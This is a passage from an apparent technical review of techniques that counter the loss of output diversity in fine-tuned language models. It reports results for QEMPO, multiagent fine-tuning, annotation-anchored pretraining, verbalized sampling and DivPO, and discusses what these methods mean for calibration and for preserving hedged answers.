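| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 6.30 | 6.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.8 | 43.8 | 5.68 | 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0 | 38.7 | 7.90 | 7.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 | 39.2 | 7.80 | 7.84 |

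The quality constraint does not always preserve quality in practice. QEMPO-KL reduced the quality of Llama-3.1-8B to 7.31, and Soft Preference Learning, which gives entropy its own weight, reduced both the model's variety and its quality. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, QEMPO at first raised entropy so much that the reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues fixed this by encouraging entropy only when the model's answers were correct. Pass@1 then stayed close to RLHF's, and pass@k was higher than RLHF's for large k, especially on hard problems.

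Training several models can also preserve different ways of reasoning. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) used three copies of a model to write answers and three more to criticise and revise them. A majority vote decided the final answer, and each writer then trained only on its own answers that agreed with the vote. This is a form of rejection sampling fine-tuning that uses the vote instead of a checker.

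Over five rounds on MATH problems, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for Mistral. A single model trained on majority answers peaked after one round and then got worse, while its answers became much more alike. The group of model copies stayed varied, but someone using only one copy might see less of that variety. The method also costs substantially more because the developer has to train and run several models.

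### Preserving variety from pretraining

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, start much earlier, during pretraining. Before each passage of text, they insert short tags for features such as its topic, location and characters. The model learns to predict the tags and then the text. In fine-tuning, tags also precede each answer, but the training loss ignores the tags. The model therefore learns how to write a good answer for given tags, without learning which tags are common in the fine-tuning data. When a user sends a prompt, the model first draws tags $z$ and then writes an answer that fits them:

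$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi_{\rm pre}(z\mid x)\,\pi_{\rm post}(y\mid x,z).$$

The researchers measured the entropy of eight features of the model's stories, including genre, location and the main character's name:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without tags | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

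The paper's headline figure, a sixfold reduction in lost diversity, applies only to the largest model. The loss was 3.7 times smaller for the smallest model and 2.3 times smaller for the middle one. Average accuracy on general tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning.

Tags are difficult to add to an existing model. The 1-billion-parameter model reached only 7.06 without tags in pretraining. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote the tags, and they replaced some ordinary text in the training data. More varied stories weren't always coherent. In one published sample, a rise in crime leads to "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

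Springer and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, without ranking any answers. Their approach might also suit best-of-n distillation. If the loss ignored the winners' tags, a reward model's preference for certain topics would not directly teach the distilled model to choose those topics more often.

### Prompting for several answers

Verbalized sampling, the prompting method proposed in the paper on typicality bias, prompts a model to list several answers with a probability for each. The system can then draw one at random according to those probabilities. In the coffee joke example, best-of-4 selection raised the share of the most common joke from 50% to 94%. If the model can still list all three jokes with their original probabilities, drawing from the list restores the original mix. If it assigns 94% to the most common joke, drawing from the list leaves that joke's share at 94%. If it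 leaves out a joke, the system can't draw it.

Springer and colleagues tested a related prompting method, asking for several different stories in one conversation, on Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters. It drew more variety out of the trained models, but not as much as the base models produced. For Qwen, the larger chat models were still less varied than the smaller ones. The missing answers may not be lost for good, since Dierking and colleagues restored much of a model's lost steerability with brief training.

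Prompting a model to add randomness to its text doesn't necessarily make its answers more varied. One method is to have the model write a random string first and use it to choose an answer. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades of blue in 100 ordinary answers but only 16 with this method. MoDA produced 40. This comparison used a single prompt.

### Repeated rounds, calibration and hedging

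The experiments differ in how closely they resemble repeated best-of-n distillation:

| Remedy | Training in the experiments | Separate rounds of selection |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE | DPO and imitation, on selected samples | Six |
| Multi-agent fine-tuning | Imitation of answers that match a majority vote | Five |
| DivPO | DPO on selected pairs | None, though one version selected new pairs at every step |
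| DARLING, inverse probability scaling, MoDA | Reinforcement learning | None |
| QEMPO | Fixed preference pairs or reinforcement learning | None |
| WiSE-FT | Imitation of fixed solutions, in some runs followed by reinforcement learning | None |
| Annotation-anchored training | Imitation of a fixed dataset | None |

The most relevant evidence therefore comes from DIVE and multi-agent fine-tuning, although both were tested on mathematics, with a checker or a vote instead of a reward model. The reinforcement-learning methods also draw new answers from a changing model, so experiments with them test whether variety survives feedback. But these methods learn from the rewards of all the answers in a group instead of keeping only the winner.

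None of these experiments measured calibration or counted hedges, and a gain in variety could make calibration worse. Suppose a model correctly names Melbourne as Australia's seat of government in 1920 in 90% of its answers and names Sydney in the other 10%. If the reward model scores both answers equally, inverse probability scaling would push the model towards naming each city half the time. Its answers would be more varied, but half would be wrong. Novelty rewards are safest on questions that have several good answers, or when a checker ensures that wrong answers get no reward.

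Selecting for variety also can't preserve hedges if the reward model is strongly biased against them. If every hedged candidate scored as far below the plain ones as the OpenAssistant reward model's averages suggest, DivPO would put the hedged replies in the bottom group at every setting of $\rho$ and could never choose one as the preferred response. It could even use them as the rejected responses in training pairs, which would make hedging even rarer. A developer who wants to keep hedges has to correct the reward model before changing the selection rule.
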